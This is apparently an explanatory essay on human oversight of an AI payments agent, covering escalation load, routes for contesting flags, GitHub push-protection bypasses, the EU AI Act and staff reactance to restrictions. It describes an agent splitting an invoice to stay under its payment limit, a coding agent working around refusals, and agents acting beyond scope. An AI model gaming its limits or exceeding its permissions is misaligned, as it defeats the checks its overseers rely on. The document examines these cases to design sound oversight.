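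Escalating every action might even be less safe than escalating only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the system escalated all 125 actions of a coding agent, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated 64% of the actions, 42% got through. Both figures are high because Turan chose difficult actions, and the pattern follows from the tiredness built into the model. No people took part, so the simulation can't show how many reviews a real finance manager could do before becoming less reliable.

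One sign that staff escalate too much is that the manager keeps answering from facts that were already on the clerk's screen. Another is that clerks escalate actions they have the authority and evidence to decide. Other signs are questions that reach the deadline unanswered and answers that take the manager only a few seconds. A high approval rate is a weaker sign, because the manager may approve nearly every request even when clerks are right to ask. For example, if clerks correctly ask about every $50,000 payment with a 0.2% chance of fraud, the manager will approve about 499 out of 500.

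Too little escalation is harder to see because it produces no records. It may come to light only when a supplier complains about a payment that a clerk approved alone. There are some earlier signs:

- Escalations fall when the queue is long or the end of the month is near.
- One clerk never asks, while a colleague with the same work asks every day.
- Invoices arrive in two parts, each just under the clerk's limit.
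- Staff ask the manager in the corridor or by chat, and the payment goes out with only the clerk's name on it.

A company can make escalation compulsory instead of relying on staff to ask. Amazon reportedly did this in March 2026, after several outages of its shopping site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists, and in its own statement called reports of new approval requirements false. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times, cites the rule without mentioning the denial.

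Other reports describe different measures. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail business. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measures cover roughly 335 systems for 90 days. Amazon does confirm one review rule, mandatory peer review for production access, which it introduced after a separate incident at AWS. Whether the sign-off rule ever existed remains disputed.

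One advantage of the reported rule is that a junior engineer doesn't have to admit to being unsure. But it sorts changes by who made them and with which tool, neither of which is a good guide to the possible damage. A junior engineer's spelling correction would need a signature, while a senior engineer's change to the checkout page wouldn't. The rule could also overwhelm the people who sign. If ten junior engineers each made five AI-assisted changes a day, a senior engineer who could review six an hour would fall behind even if they spent an entire eight-hour day on reviews.

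Applying extra checks to 335 critical systems seems a better approach, because it is based on what a mistake could break. These checks might still not have prevented the one outage that Amazon links to an AI tool, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A senior colleague might have caught the mistake, but only if the request had shown where the advice came from. Amazon says its systems let one user's error spread further than it should have, and requiring a second person's approval doesn't fix that.

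## Designing the option to contest

The clerk's new prompt ends with a button marked "Report a mistake". An escalation ends when someone decides on the payment, but a dispute may continue for a week after the money is sent, because a faulty judgement that nobody corrects will recur with the next invoice.

Staff in the payments team might press the button in three situations:

- **The flag is wrong.** The gate blocks a $600 payment to a printing firm because the account is new. The company has paid into that account for two years, but a colleague recently created a fresh supplier record, and the payment history stayed with the old one.
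- **The agent's approach is wrong, though each step is allowed.** The agent may pay up to $1,000 without asking. It splits a $2,700 invoice into three payments of $900 and sends the first.
- **A colleague accepted a risk that they should have refused.** Another clerk confirmed a supplier's new account by phone, but the number in the acceptance record appears only in the email that announced the change.

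One inbox for all these disputes would work badly. The agent's owner can repair a supplier record but is the wrong person to judge a clerk's phone call. The disputes also differ in urgency, because the printing firm's money is safely on hold while the agent could send the next $900 at any moment. Here is a route for each dispute.

| | Wrong flag | Wrong approach | Wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
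| Evidence from the objector | A fact that the gate missed or has wrong, such as the old payment history | The instruction or rule, and the steps that together defeat it | The acceptance record, and what is wrong with it |
| Who reconsiders | The finance manager for this payment, the agent's owner for the rule | The agent's owner | The finance manager, or the security team if the manager accepted the risk |
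| Does the action wait? | Yes, it stays blocked | The whole task stops, including steps that would pass | Payments that rely on the acceptance wait for one working day, unless the reviewer extends this |
| Uphold the judgement | The payment stays blocked | The agent resumes | The acceptance stands |
| Grant a dated exception | Pay this account until 30 June | Split this one invoice, this week only | Pay up to $500 into the account until Friday |
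| Change the rule | Payment history follows a supplier to a new record | The $1,000 limit applies to the invoice | Only a call to a number already on file counts |
| Withdraw the permission | Rarely fits, unless the check uncovers real fraud | The agent can no longer split invoices | The gate stops all payments to the account |

Reviewers will probably favour exceptions because they are quicker than changing a rule. But if the printing firm sends an invoice every week and each dispute takes ten minutes, staff will spend nearly nine hours a year on disputes caused by the faulty record. Putting an end date on each exception makes somebody look at the rule again. A loosened rule needs the same test on last month's log as any new rule, since a change that releases the printing firm's payment might also release a fraudster's.

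The one-day pause in the last column is a compromise. It gives someone time to read the objection before the money leaves, but doesn't let a single employee hold up a supplier's payment indefinitely just by disagreeing with a colleague.

### Evidence that a flag is wrong

An objection that says only "This is obviously fine" gives a reviewer nothing to check. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should persuade an organisation, by its own standards, to reverse a model's decision. They find that the usual explanations of a model's behaviour are weak evidence, because they can show that the model makes errors on similar cases but not that it made one in the case being contested.

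They instead accept evidence that the data about the case is wrong, that the decision ignored a fact that would overturn it, or that other equally well-supported models disagree. They write about people whom software has refused a loan or accused of cheating, but the first two kinds of evidence suit the payments team well. The printing firm's missing history is wrong data, and a confirmed phone call is an overlooked fact. Disagreement between models is less useful here. If two equally good fraud detectors disagree about an email, the clerk has a reason to phone the supplier, but not yet to pay.

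Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out disputes about the organisation's own standards, but staff need a way to raise those too. A clerk may agree that an account is 80 days old and still think that a 90-day rule is too strict, and correcting the data will not settle that disagreement.

### How GitHub handles a disputed block

GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, uses a version of the first route. Its push protection scans changes before they reach a shared repository and blocks any that contain a secret, such as a password or an access token. The developer can remove the secret or, if the settings allow it, bypass the block by choosing one of three reasons. By default, anyone with permission to change the repository can bypass the block, according to GitHub's *About push protection*.

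| Reason given | What it amounts to | What happens to the alert |
|---|---|---|
| It's a false positive | Contesting the flag | Closed |
| It's used in tests | Contesting the danger | Closed |
| I'll fix it later | Accepting the risk for now | Stays open, and GitHub notifies the developer and the repository's administrators |

The menu separates contesting a risk from accepting it, which most permission prompts don't. But it also makes a false answer convenient, because a developer in a hurry can avoid the open alert that comes with admitting a secret is real by calling it a false positive, which closes the alert. GitHub records every bypass in an audit log and emails owners and security managers who have opted in, so somebody could notice, but there is no open alert to remind them to check.

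Developers do bypass warnings about real secrets. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar tool at a software company with more than a thousand developers. The developers classified half of the warnings as false positives. They also bypassed warnings because they were short of time, because removing a secret from a project's full history was difficult, or because they thought the risk was low. The company runs a second scan later to catch real secrets that got through, and the study recommends that other companies do the same. A payments team could have someone check a sample of the flags that staff dismissed as mistaken.

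GitHub also offers a stricter version, delegated bypass, in which someone else must approve the bypass. GitHub's *Secret scanning's delegated bypass controls for push protection (public beta)*, which introduced the feature, described it as help for organisations where people were committing many live secrets. The developer submits a request with a comment. Designated reviewers get an email and have seven days to approve or deny the request before it expires. According to GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection*, reviewers see who tried to push, to which repository and file, and when, so the developer has to use the comment to argue for the bypass.

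The block stays in place throughout, and silence never counts as approval. Organisations can also see how many requests are in each state and how long reviews take on average, according to GitHub's *Metrics for push protection bypass requests* (2024). These numbers are useful for any dispute route, because long waits probably discourage objections as much as escalations.

Several details would need to change for payments. Approval covers later changes that contain the same secret, and the documentation mentions no end date, so it works as an exception with no expiry date. Neither approving nor denying a request corrects the detection rule. According to GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection*, reviewers, organisation owners and security managers can also bypass blocks without asking anyone. That may be reasonable for code, but a finance manager who disputes the block on their own $50,000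 payment should need a second person's agreement.

An organisation can also let software approve the requests. This could work well if the software checks a fact, such as whether the exposed token still works, but would be pointless if it approved anything labelled "false positive".

Exemptions go furthest, because GitHub skips the check entirely and creates no bypass request. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to exempt a team or an app in a single repository's settings, as GitHub's *Push protection exemptions from repository settings* (2026) explains. GitHub's *Exempting trusted actors from push protection* presents this as an option for trusted automation that pushes many changes, but warns that secrets may leak. A coding agent also pushes many changes, so a frustrated team may be tempted to exempt it. Push protection would then no longer block the agent, so the team would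 have no blocks to contest and no record of blocks or disputes.

In *Resolving GitHub security alerts*, the UK's environment department (Defra) requires approval both for bypassing a block and for dismissing an alert afterwards. If only bypasses needed approval, staff who couldn't get one approved might find it easier to dismiss the alert later.

### What hospitals learned about reason menus

Hospitals have for years asked clinicians to explain why they override software alerts. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, the software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert and choose a reason. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 such alerts, or about 92%.

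Many of the overrides behind that figure may have been right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a review of 382 medication alerts, judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share for all alerts is probably higher. In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged about two-thirds of 496 overrides acceptable. It judged the other 158 inappropriate because the drug combination put the patient at risk of seizures, dangerously low blood pressure or other harm.

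The reasons clinicians chose barely distinguish the two groups. In the primary care study, the most common was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. A doctor who chooses it agrees with the alert and promises to act on it, so the hospital doesn't learn whether the alert was wrong. It also can't tell whether the monitoring happened unless somebody checks.

Larger menus can produce even less information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides in two Saudi hospitals, where staff had eleven reasons to choose from. They chose none in 37.7% of cases. In another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that somebody overrode the alert. They typed a reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

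Some reasons for overriding an alert identify a fault. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, includes one such reason, that the allergy information in the patient's record is inaccurate. Someone could correct that record once and prevent every later false alert about it. If choosing the reason only closes the window, the next doctor will see the same alert.

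For payments, each reason on the menu should trigger a different action. "The record is wrong" could open the supplier record for correction. "I've checked this" could open a prompt for the time of the call and the phone number. "The risk is real, but I accept it" should go in the acceptance record, and "The rule doesn't fit" should go to the agent's owner. A reason that triggers no action can probably be removed. This design is still untested, and people can choose the wrong reason even from a short menu, so the sample checks remain necessary.

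### Telling an agent to abandon its approach

A person who dislikes an agent's plan can usually refuse only its next request. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was debugging with Codex, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission, when it worked around several refusals. The interviewee thought the agent had ignored them, but it may not have. An agent that can't read one file may find an acceptable way to do without it, which is often what the user wants.

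Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. They contrast "you are not allowed to read my passwords file" with "do not attempt any action that requires you to have access to my password". The second instruction also rules out routes the user hasn't thought of.

This recommendation rests on one of 18 interviewees. The survey has no figure to support it because the researchers dropped their question about unexpected behaviour after a pre-test. Two other interviewees described a related problem, in which an agent kept within its permissions but still did something nobody wanted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, and it changed others as well. The other found that an agent with full permission created extra files.

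The payments prompt could therefore offer two refusals: "Don't make this payment" and "Stop working this way". If the clerk chose the second, the gate would hold everything in the task and prompt the clerk to finish a sentence such as "The agent must not…". For the split invoice, the clerk might write "pay an invoice in parts to stay under the limit".

The owner then has to turn that sentence into a rule that the gate can enforce, such as adding up all payments against one invoice before applying the $1,000 limit. This is harder for an objection like "Don't pressure suppliers into accepting late payment", which has no obvious numeric limit, so the owner may have to withdraw the agent's permission to email suppliers about due dates. The task should stay on hold until the owner has decided, even if this delays some harmless payments.

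### Contesting the reasons one at a time

In the approaches covered so far, the objector disputes a whole judgement. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, October 2026) describes a design that lets a person dispute the separate arguments behind a judgement.

Akhtar and Freeman consider a maker of heating and ventilation equipment, where agents propose labels for sensor data and repair records. A human steward reviews each label before it enters the company's catalogue. They worry that a one-click approval leaves no record of what the steward checked, and that a correction sent by email never reaches the agent, which then repeats the mistake.

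For disputed labels, several agents each put forward arguments with a cited source and a starting score between 0 and 1. The steward can accept, reject, change or add arguments, and the software recalculates the result each time. An argument gains strength from those that support it and loses strength to those that attack it:

new strength = *s*(starting score + 0.3 × supporters' total strength − 0.3 × attackers' total strength)

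Here *s*(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), which keeps every strength between 0 and 1. The software repeats the calculation ten times so that changes in one argument reach the others. It then scores each label by adding the strengths of the arguments for it and subtracting the strengths of those against it.

In the paper's invented example, a fault in a ventilation unit could be labelled "sensor drift" or "damper linkage failure" (a loose part that moves an air flap). The fault code is one argument for sensor drift, with a starting score of 0.70. Its two supporters have scores of 0.65 and 0.80, and its two attackers have 0.75 each. The first round changes its score to *s*(0.70 + 0.435 − 0.45) = *s*(0.685), or about 0.665. After ten rounds, sensor drift scores 0.907 and damper linkage failure scores 0.839.

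The steward then checks the sources and rejects one argument for sensor drift, because the service bulletin it cites covers units 1000 to 1999 and this unit is number 2407. The steward also adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor didn't fix the fault. The score for sensor drift falls to −1.016, and linkage failure now ranks first. The record keeps the rejected argument and why it was rejected, so a later reader can see what changed the result.

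The arithmetic is the weaker part of the design. Akhtar and Freeman chose the starting scores to illustrate the method, and they point out that it treats two arguments drawn from the same repair claim as independent. In payments, one fact can outweigh any number of arguments. If Delmar's accounts team says that it hasn't changed banks, five plausible points in favour of the new account shouldn't matter. A payments company could keep the list of reasons, let staff add to it or strike reasons out, and leave the decision to a person.

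Full argument is also too slow for routine work. In Akhtar and Freeman's demonstration with 247 sensors, only the 18 ambiguous ones would get a full argument, and the rest would get a shorter review. The examples are synthetic, parts of the design are only proposals, and Akhtar and Freeman haven't measured its effect on workload or accuracy.

Their treatment of precedents is the most useful idea for disputes about a colleague's acceptance. Agents may rely on an earlier decision only after someone has verified and promoted it. If a reviewer later demotes it, the software flags every decision that relied on it. Likewise, when someone in the payments team withdraws the acceptance based on the wrong phone number, the software should flag every payment into that account and any standing rule someone has since written for it, so that the company doesn't correct one record and keep paying the fraudster.

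### How rarely agent systems offer this

In September 2026, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues reviewed 89 sources for *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a person, limit it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably manage all three, though this doesn't show which of the three is missing.

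In their August audit of 63 documents, Shi and DiFranzo found only one with a clear way to challenge an action. That document is about contestable AI in general and doesn't describe a working agent. None of the 46 research papers had a clear way to challenge an action. Another 28 documents had a partial one, which could include a feedback form with no stated review. The audit covers only public documents, and one person did the coding.

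Shi and DiFranzo also say that a dispute needs a reference number for the action, a named reviewer, evidence kept long enough for someone to discover the problem, and a remedy. People who never used the agent should be able to start a dispute. An unpaid supplier, for example, should need only the invoice number, not access to the company's logs.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes part of this compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can decline to use them in a particular situation, disregard, override or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign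 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Under Article 14, a recruiter who thinks the software has ranked an applicant unfairly must be able to set the ranking aside. The article doesn't require anyone to reconsider the ranking rule afterwards, and it gives the recruiter no way to challenge a colleague who accepted a bad ranking. It generally doesn't require a second person to check the decision either. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

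The duties were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the payments company would be building its dispute routes by choice.

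### Protecting people who object

A legal power to override is of little use to someone who is afraid to use it. Rahman and colleagues discovered this fear by accident when some developers in their pilot surveys were nervous about explaining why they had bypassed a warning. The developers thought they might be blamed for a security weakness, so the researchers made the final survey anonymous. Those developers had overridden a warning rather than challenged a colleague, but the fear probably applies to both. For example, a clerk who disputes a flag and turns out to be wrong has left a signed record of arguing for a fraudulent payment.

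Fear may also affect what people write. Free-text reasons in the Saudi hospitals included "allowed by doctor" and "as order by consultant dr.". These may be accurate, but they shift responsibility to somebody more senior, and the hospital learns nothing from them about the alert.

The company can reduce the danger by separating responsibility for the objection from responsibility for the decision. The clerk who disputes the printing firm's flag is responsible for giving true evidence, and the finance manager who lifts the block is responsible for accepting the risk. If the payment then goes wrong, the log should show that the clerk raised the objection and the manager made the decision. A mistaken objection made in good faith shouldn't count against the clerk in a performance review, and neither should the time it took.

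Objecting is harder when a colleague has accepted the risk, particularly if the colleague is the clerk's manager. The person who accepted the risk shouldn't choose the reviewer or be able to close the case. The form can include a question about the record, such as "Which fact is missing or wrong?", so that the clerk doesn't have to accuse anyone. The colleague should also see the evidence and be able to reply, since the suspicious phone number might be on an old contract.

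Anonymity is worth offering when a reviewer can check the evidence without knowing who reported it, for example by comparing the phone number with the supplier's file. In a team of two clerks, though, the other clerk will guess at once who complained, and the company shouldn't promise more secrecy than it can deliver. The security team could review some randomly chosen acceptances every week, so that a reopened case doesn't always mean somebody complained.

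The records also need limits. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can turn into surveillance of workers. If managers can search for the employees who object most often, staff will soon learn to click "Approve" instead of objecting. The agent's owner needs to know which rules staff dispute and how those disputes end, and can learn both without seeing the objectors' names.

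## When staff feel they have no real choice

Suppose the finance manager reads about a fraud at another company and writes to the payments team: "With immediate effect, clerks must not approve changes of bank details under any circumstances." Until then, the clerk could approve a change after confirming it by phone, and had done so for years without a loss. A week later, a supplier moves to a new bank. The clerk phones to check, then logs in to the bank's own website, which has no gate or prompt, and pays the invoice by hand.

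The clerk spent fifteen minutes making the payment manually, when "Ask the finance manager" would have taken one click. The clerk may have wanted to avoid a long wait for the answer, or may have felt reactance, the urge to win back a choice that somebody has taken away. If it was reactance, a stricter memo would probably make things worse.

### From a lost freedom to a bypass

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on the research since then, describe four steps:

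1. People believe they have a freedom. They have to know about it and feel able to use it, so a new clerk who was never allowed to approve bank details has nothing to lose.
2. Something removes the freedom or threatens it. A ban removes it, while pressure from a colleague only threatens it. Even a kindness can be a threat if the person feels obliged to return it.
3. The person feels reactance. In 2005, the communication researchers Dillard and Shen tested several accounts of this state, and the one that fitted best was a blend of anger and negative thoughts. The clerk is annoyed, and is also thinking that the finance manager has never phoned a supplier in their life.
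4. The person tries to restore the freedom.

The most direct way to restore the freedom is to do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21, making them underage. People may also encourage others to break the rule, or become hostile to whoever imposed it. The forbidden option often becomes more attractive, so the clerk may care more about approving bank details than they did before the memo.

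Harsher threats tend to arouse more reactance. A second threat soon after the first may also provoke a stronger reaction, because the person is already angry and looking for signs of control. Siegel and Rosenberg call this a "reactive spiral". It is a recent proposal, but it would matter to a clerk who meets several restrictions in one morning.

Reactance can also fade without the person agreeing to the rule. People try hardest to regain a freedom when doing so looks moderately difficult, and may give up when it looks impossible, a state known as learned helplessness. If a clerk stops complaining about the memo, a manager who only counts complaints can't tell whether the clerk has accepted it or now approves whatever the screen suggests because objecting never worked.

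### How researchers measure it

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so early researchers inferred it from what people did. Most researchers now use questionnaires based on Dillard and Shen's work, which measure the threat separately from the response to it. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, uses four items to measure the threat, including whether the message "tried to make a decision for me". Another four cover whether it made the person feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry, and three cover whether their thoughts about it were negative.

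A company could use the same items to ask staff about a permission prompt. It is useful to score annoyance separately from the feeling that the prompt makes decisions for them, because a slow, badly designed screen also annoys people, but there is no obvious reason they would feel it was making their decisions. Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2015) developed the Salzburger State Reactance Scale for a wider range of situations, and it also includes items on aggressive intentions.

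Other questionnaires measure how prone a person is to reactance in general. Wall and Palvia (2013) found in *Control-Related Motivations and Information Security Policy Compliance* that US municipal employees who disliked complying with other people's demands were less inclined to follow security policy, but they had only 31 usable responses. Rosenberg and colleagues report doubts about whether such scales measure a stable trait. The scales would also be a poor way to choose reviewers, because a company that screened out people who resist pressure would be left with those least likely to refuse a bad payment.

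The average effects of threatening wording are modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies of persuasive messages. Wording that threatened people's freedom correlated with reactance at 0.20, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people. Anger in turn correlated with being persuaded at −0.23. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and also found broad support for reactance theory, though results varied considerably between studies. However, an employer's rule is harder to ignore than a message about drinking or sunscreen.

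### What happens when employers tighten the rules

Security policies are a closer match for the finance manager's memo. Lowry and Moody (2015), in *Proposing the control-reactance compliance model (CRCM) to explain opposing motivations to comply*, studied how 320 working professionals in various industries would react to a typical memo announcing a new security policy. In their model, the same memo can push people towards compliance through the organisation's controls and away from it by threatening their freedom. The results largely supported the model, but they concern people's motives and likely reactions, not what people did in the months after a real memo.

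The 2014 study *Employees’ Compliance with BYOD Security Policy* also measured intentions, among staff who use their own phones and laptops for work ("bring your own device", or BYOD). Staff were less inclined to comply if they felt that the policy threatened their freedom, and more inclined if they thought it fair and effective. The more trouble compliance seemed to involve, the more the policy felt like a threat to freedom. Security training had mixed effects, because it convinced people that the precautions worked but also made them more aware of the trouble involved.

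*Leveraging fairness and reactance theories to deter reactive computer abuse* (Lowry, Posey and colleagues, 2015) looked beyond intentions to "reactive computer abuse", in which employees retaliate against tighter security rules by misusing the organisation's systems. Among 553 working professionals, those who thought their employer had explained the new rules adequately felt much less restricted and trusted the employer more. This trust accounted for the whole link between adequate explanations and less abuse. Advance notice made the explanations seem more adequate. The severity, certainty and speed of punishment had no significant influence on abuse.

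The finance manager's threat of disciplinary action may therefore have no effect. But these are associations between people's perceptions and abuse, and the cause could partly run the other way. If employees who already distrust the company find any explanation inadequate, a better memo would help less than the figures suggest.

In a case study by Strich and colleagues, loan officers had to enter applicants' details into an AI system and pass on its decision. Some quietly took back control by manipulating the details to influence the result. A payments company could miss this kind of bypass because its log would show staff using the system as required and following every decision.

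### An AI that leaves one option

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when software narrows a person's options. Two of its authors, Sterz and Langer, also worked on the four conditions for effective oversight. The analysis covered 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone online. Each participant watched ten 40-second flights. Every flight ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or a nearby obstacle, and the participant then had seven seconds to choose an action.

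The screen always listed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. One group could choose any of them. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it didn't recommend, leaving four, two or one available. In the first nine flights, only one action saved the drone, and the AI never removed it. People with one option could therefore only click the right action or let the drone crash.

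Participants rated their autonomy out of 7 after the first, fifth, ninth and tenth flights, partly by saying whether they were so restricted that they could hardly make their own decisions. These average ratings follow from the paper's statistical model.

| Actions left | After flight 1 | After flight 5 | After flight 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 |
| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 |
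| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 |

Overall, people with one option felt significantly less autonomous than those with two, four or six. They also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did. The other three groups didn't differ reliably from one another, so Faas and colleagues suggest that people may not need many options to feel autonomous, as long as they have some choice.

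The gap in felt autonomy between people with one option and the other groups was small after one flight and wider after five. It widened mostly because the other groups felt more autonomous with practice. The ratings of people with one option hardly fell between the first and ninth flights, although Faas and colleagues describe the effect as one that grew over time. A short demonstration of a new approval screen might therefore not reveal the problem, since staff may not notice what they lack until they have used the screen for a while.

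The group with one option also decided faster and made fewer mistakes, but only because the AI was always right. If the AI had greyed out the only safe action, nobody in that group could have saved the drone. Real software makes mistakes, and catching them is the main reason to have a reviewer.

Among people who did have a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. Feeling autonomous may help people perform well, but success may also have made participants feel more autonomous, because they learned after every flight whether they had saved the drone.

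The experiment has other limits. It involved about ten minutes of work with an imaginary drone, and the number of options made no difference to how much people enjoyed the task. It also measured autonomy, not reactance, and participants could feel restricted without being angry. They also had no way to bypass the AI.

### Which decisions staff want to keep

Reactance starts with a freedom people think they have, so it helps to know which decisions staff regard as theirs. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI in their work. They emailed 8,000 developers, received 1,193 responses and kept the 448 that were properly completed and had enough written detail to analyse. Three language models placed 1,535 answers about particular tasks on a five-level scale of AI autonomy, and two researchers who recoded a sample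 agreed closely with the results.

In 74% of the answers, the developer wanted at least to approve the AI's work before it took effect. In 10%, they would let the AI decide and act unless they stopped it, and in 16% they would leave the task almost entirely to the AI. They wanted the most control over design, planning and work with people, such as mentoring, and the least over testing and security checks.

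How people felt about a task also mattered:

- Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work instead of just making suggestions. The odds were 18% lower for each standard deviation of accountability.
- Those who identified more strongly with a task were less willing to let AI decide without their approval (22% lower odds).
- Those who found a task more demanding were more willing to let AI decide (20% higher odds).

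One developer said that approving a change "puts my name on it". The payments clerk might feel the same, and would have good reason to be angry about a system that left them no room for judgement but still logged their name. A clerk who is proud of knowing the suppliers may resent losing the decision about bank details far more than the routine matching of invoices.

But job type and attitudes to a task are poor guides to how much autonomy any one person will accept. In Choudhuri and colleagues' main model, the measured factors explained only about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Allowing for consistent differences between individuals raised this to 49%. An owner who wants to know which decisions the clerks care about should ask them before changing the rules. The developers worked at a company that strongly favours AI, and they were describing their preferences,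 so they may behave differently when a deadline is close.

### Wording

None of these studies measured reactance in people approving an AI agent's actions, so applying their findings to a permission prompt takes some guesswork. Two experiments with other kinds of software help show how to word the prompt.

In *Don’t touch that dial* (2023), Heatherly, Baker and Canfield asked 500 Americans to imagine getting a message from a smart thermostat about a new temperature. Depending on the version, the setting "might", "will" or "must" change, or "has" changed. People who read "must" rated the threat to their freedom at 3.03 out of 5 and their anger at 2.00, compared with 2.21 and 1.37 for those who read "might". "Will" and "has" didn't differ reliably from "might". The wording didn't significantly affect how likely people were to accept the new temperature.

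In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), Cox, Wester and van Berkel asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to do something inadvisable, such as order an unhealthy meal, and gave them advice from a chatbot. A direct chatbot told them what they should and shouldn't do. A polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. A third pretended to let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself. The direct style provoked the most reactance and was the least persuasive. The polite style provoked the least reactance and was the most persuasive, but people found it dull. They found the slips more surprising and funnier, though the slips provoked some reactance.

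A payment prompt doesn't need comic timing, and it shouldn't copy the polite style too closely. "Have you considered asking the finance manager?" would mislead a clerk who has no choice. "Changes of bank details need a second person's approval" is better because it states the rule without giving an order, much as "will" did in the thermostat study, and is clearly not advice.

Some researchers have added a reminder to their messages saying that the person is free to refuse. Rosenberg and colleagues report that this can reduce reactance and increase compliance, but can backfire when the message is already gentle. The reminder would suit a prompt where "Refuse" is a normal answer, but it would be untrue in the finance manager's memo.

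Better wording is easy to introduce and may irritate staff less. The thermostat results give little reason to expect much more, because "must" made people angrier but they were just as likely to comply. But they were responding to a single message about an imaginary house, and a clerk who reads "must" every day for a year may react differently.

### Reasons for a restriction

Heatherly and colleagues also varied whether the thermostat gave a reason. When the new temperature was within the range people had chosen earlier, they rated their willingness to accept it at about 3.7 out of 5 with or without a reason. When it was two degrees colder than their lowest setting, willingness was 2.82 without a reason and 3.46 with one. The 3.46 didn't differ reliably from the ratings for temperatures people liked, so statistically a reason made up for the unwanted temperature.

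This fits with the study of 553 professionals, in which adequate explanations were associated with weaker feelings of restriction. It also suggests that, with limited space on a prompt, a blocked payment needs a justification but a routine approval probably doesn't.

However, the thermostat's "reason" was only the temperature, humidity and wind speed outside, which didn't explain why the house should be colder. People may have assumed there was a sensible connection, or simply liked being told something. So a company could probably make staff more compliant by giving them an explanation that doesn't justify the rule, and nobody would find out whether the rule made sense.

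To guard against this, the reason should be one the clerk can check and dispute. "For security reasons" is too vague for that. A better reason would be "This account is nine days old, and the only phone number we called came from the email that announced it," because the clerk may know that the number also appears on an old contract.

### Real alternatives

In the drone experiment, going from one option to two seemed to matter more than going from two to six. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a persuasion study with a similar result, in which messages about preventing cancer aroused less reactance when they offered a choice of sunscreen or protective clothing than when they suggested only one. People may be content with a say in how they follow a rule, even if they aren't free to ignore it.

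For a change to a supplier's bank details, the clerk could choose which of two colleagues gives the second approval, or offer to pay the old account while the check continues. Both options satisfy the rule, but neither restores the clerk's power to approve the change alone, so a clerk who particularly values that power may still object.

The alternatives have to differ in ways that matter to the person using them. Three buttons that all send the same message to the same manager amount to one option. Too many distinct options could also be a burden, since people with four or six options in the drone experiment found the task more demanding than people with one did.

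### Control over timing

Giving staff control over timing is often easier than giving them control over the decision itself. If a payment is due on Friday, the clerk can deal with it on Tuesday morning or Wednesday afternoon without extra risk, provided it stays on hold until then. A "Later" button, or the option to receive prompts one by one or in two daily batches, would let staff finish what they are doing first. Cox and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts to spend less time on social media provoked reactance when they didn't suit what the person was doing.

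Giving staff more choice may worsen their performance. Faas and colleagues describe an experiment by De Vreede and colleagues in which some people could choose for each decision whether to see an AI's advice, while others always saw it. Those who could choose felt more autonomous but performed worse, perhaps because they looked at the advice, which was mostly accurate, less often. The clerk should therefore be able to postpone a prompt, but not to hide the warning about a new account and approve the payment anyway.

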